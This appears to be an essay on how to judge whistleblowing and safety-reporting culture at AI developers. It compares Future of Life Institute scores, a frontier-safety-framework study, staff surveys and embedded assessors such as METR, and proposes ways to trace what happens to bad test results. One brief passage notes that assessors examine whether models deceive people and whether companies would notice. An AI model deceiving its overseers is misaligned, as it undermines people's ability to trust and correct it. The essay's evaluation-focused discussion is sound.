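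Scores can also change when the company does not. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an average of 2.32, including 10 out of 10 for stating that nondisclosure agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. A year later the institute gave xAI 1.0 overall and 0 on that item. There are no reports that xAI changed its contracts, but it did not return the 2026 survey, and the institute may have marked xAI's older answers more strictly.

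Google's score, by contrast, rose from 1.54 to 5.6, which the institute based on Google's survey answers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that Google's openness about its policy was an example of progress. It is an odd kind of progress, since the public still can't read the policy. Google scored 9 for its treatment of nondisclosure agreements after answering that its agreements contain no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing AI safety concerns. Yet The A.V. Club reported that, in November 2026, DeepMind researchers were asking for release from those agreements.

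One of the institute's indicators comes closer to what Westrum meant. It rates each company's "reporting culture" using past cases, contracts, leaders' statements and leaks. The institute is right to look at conduct, but it treats a low number of leaks as a good sign, even though frightened staff also leak little. Under Google DeepMind it lists the case of Victoria Woodall, who worked in sales at Google's British business and lost all three of her claims at an employment tribunal. Her case has almost nothing to do with how DeepMind's researchers report a failed test. The evidence also stops before the attack on Hugging Face and the October dismissals, so OpenAI's current grade reflects neither.

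### xAI's score for speaking up

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. xAI reportedly scored 75 per cent on the criterion that asks whether a company has a strong culture of speaking up.

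That looks absurd next to the 1.0 out of 10 that the Future of Life Institute gave xAI's whistleblowing policy. The likely explanation is a single statement by xAI, recorded by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, that its employees have "whistleblower protections" that let them take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Someone grading only the framework has to give credit for a sentence like that. Stelling and colleagues warn that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may not do what they have written.

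xAI's 75 per cent reflects what the company has promised in writing. It does not show how many of its staff feel free to speak, or whether anyone there has ever used the protection. xAI could gain or lose the score by adding or deleting one sentence in a document, without any engineer's manager behaving differently. The sentence may not even add much to employees' rights, because Californian law already protected those who reported lawbreaking to the government. The study is useful for finding gaps in what companies have promised, but it does not measure culture, and readers who see "speak-up culture" next to a percentage may easily miss that.

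### Why a good policy fits more than one culture

Bureaucratic companies ought to be good at writing whistleblowing policies. They like defined channels, deadlines and forms, all of which earn points in outside ratings. A generative company also has reasons to write a policy, since a new employee may not know whom to ask and even a good company has some bad managers. A pathological company may have one because its lawyers or investors insisted, and can rely on fear to keep people from using it.

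In 2024, OpenAI had a good reporting channel but also acted in ways that discouraged criticism. According to AIWI, OpenAI's anonymous hotline had been available since April of that year, and OpenAI later wrote that it had "long had" its policy on raising concerns. Someone rating the company on its hotline that spring would have given it a decent mark. But its exit contracts still put critics' equity at risk that April, and the four current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in June withheld their names.

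Meta is a more recent case. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's policy scores reasonable, but says the company undermined them by enforcing a nondisparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

AIWI's interviews and anonymous survey are the closest thing to direct evidence from staff. Many insiders did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took a course on internal whistleblowing. AIWI publishes no figures and does not name the companies, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, if staff fear indirect consequences, a policy that forbids dismissal and demotion will do little to reassure them.

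Staff may have good reason to be cautious. According to AIWI, 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. This is partly because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, but the figure will probably still worry an engineer deciding whether to use her company's hotline.

### Assessors inside the companies

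An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with long-term access inside a developer. Assessors could in principle see whether people follow a policy, which raters who rely on documents cannot do.

METR's access has grown in stages. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that, for one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. The six-day investigation at OpenAI followed that summer.

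On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. These terms seem better than the earlier ones. In the spring, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish results of pre-release tests, and that some findings stayed internal.

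Readers lose little if a company redacts details of a model's design. But if it redacts the name of the team that withheld a bad result for six weeks, it removes what someone trying to classify the company's culture would most want to know, and it could sincerely say that it was protecting employees' privacy. METR wrote in both its spring report and its later report on OpenAI that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

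Money may also influence assessors. When the institute asked about its evaluators' independence, OpenAI listed METR among those with no financial ties to it and among those with no commercial dependence on it. Apollo Research was on neither list, perhaps because OpenAI pays it for testing. Payment doesn't make an assessor dishonest, but an assessor that needs a company's business has a reason to soften its criticism, especially of managers, who may take offence.

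A bank can't send its examiners away if it dislikes their findings, because the law put them there, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. More importantly for judging culture, none of these assessors seems to have been asked to find out whether staff are willing to report problems. Their published work covers what models can do, whether they deceive people, and whether the company would notice. An assessor could study these questions well for a year without asking engineers what happens when they disagree with their managers.

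Assessors may learn some of this anyway through informal conversations with staff, who may also bring them warnings that have stalled inside the company. That would be useful, but after the dismissal of METR's technical contact at OpenAI, staff there may need a clear written promise before they say much to assessors.

### Observations that would separate the types

Someone with this kind of access would need to find out whether staff fear punishment and whether warnings lead to change. The first mainly separates pathological companies from the rest, and the second mainly separates bureaucratic companies from generative ones. The table gives four observations that could help, with the results one would expect from Westrum's descriptions.

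| Observation | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety staff who agree, anonymously, that messengers do not suffer | Low | Fairly high | Very high |
| The path of 30 bad test results, from discovery onwards | Many stop at a manager, often with no record | Most end in a closed ticket, with little change outside the team | Most lead to a fix, and someone checks similar tests |
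| Pay and promotion of people who raised concerns, two years later | Worse than for similar colleagues | About the same | The same or better |
| Bad results at the meeting that decides on a release | Missing or softened | Present in the standard form, with little discussion | Explained by the person who found them, doubts included |

The survey would be the cheapest option. The Future of Life Institute suggests as good practice that at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That is a reasonable start, but in a safety department of 200 people it would allow 60 who did not agree. If most of those 60 ran the tests that can delay a release, the company would meet the threshold despite having a serious problem. The results would need to be broken down by team, with small teams combined so that managers could not guess who had written what.

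Comparing careers is harder, because few people raise serious concerns and those who do may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Some will be unusually good at their jobs, and others will be difficult to work with for reasons unrelated to safety. It would take data from several years or several companies to conclude much.

Tracking what happens to test results is probably the best use of an assessor's time. It doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit, and it would catch warnings that everyone acknowledged and then forgot. The assessor, not the company, should choose the 30 results from the raw test records, since a list of formal complaints would leave out every problem that someone was afraid to report. METR's six staff at Anthropic could probably do this within a few months, if the company agreed to make it part of their job and let them publish their findings.
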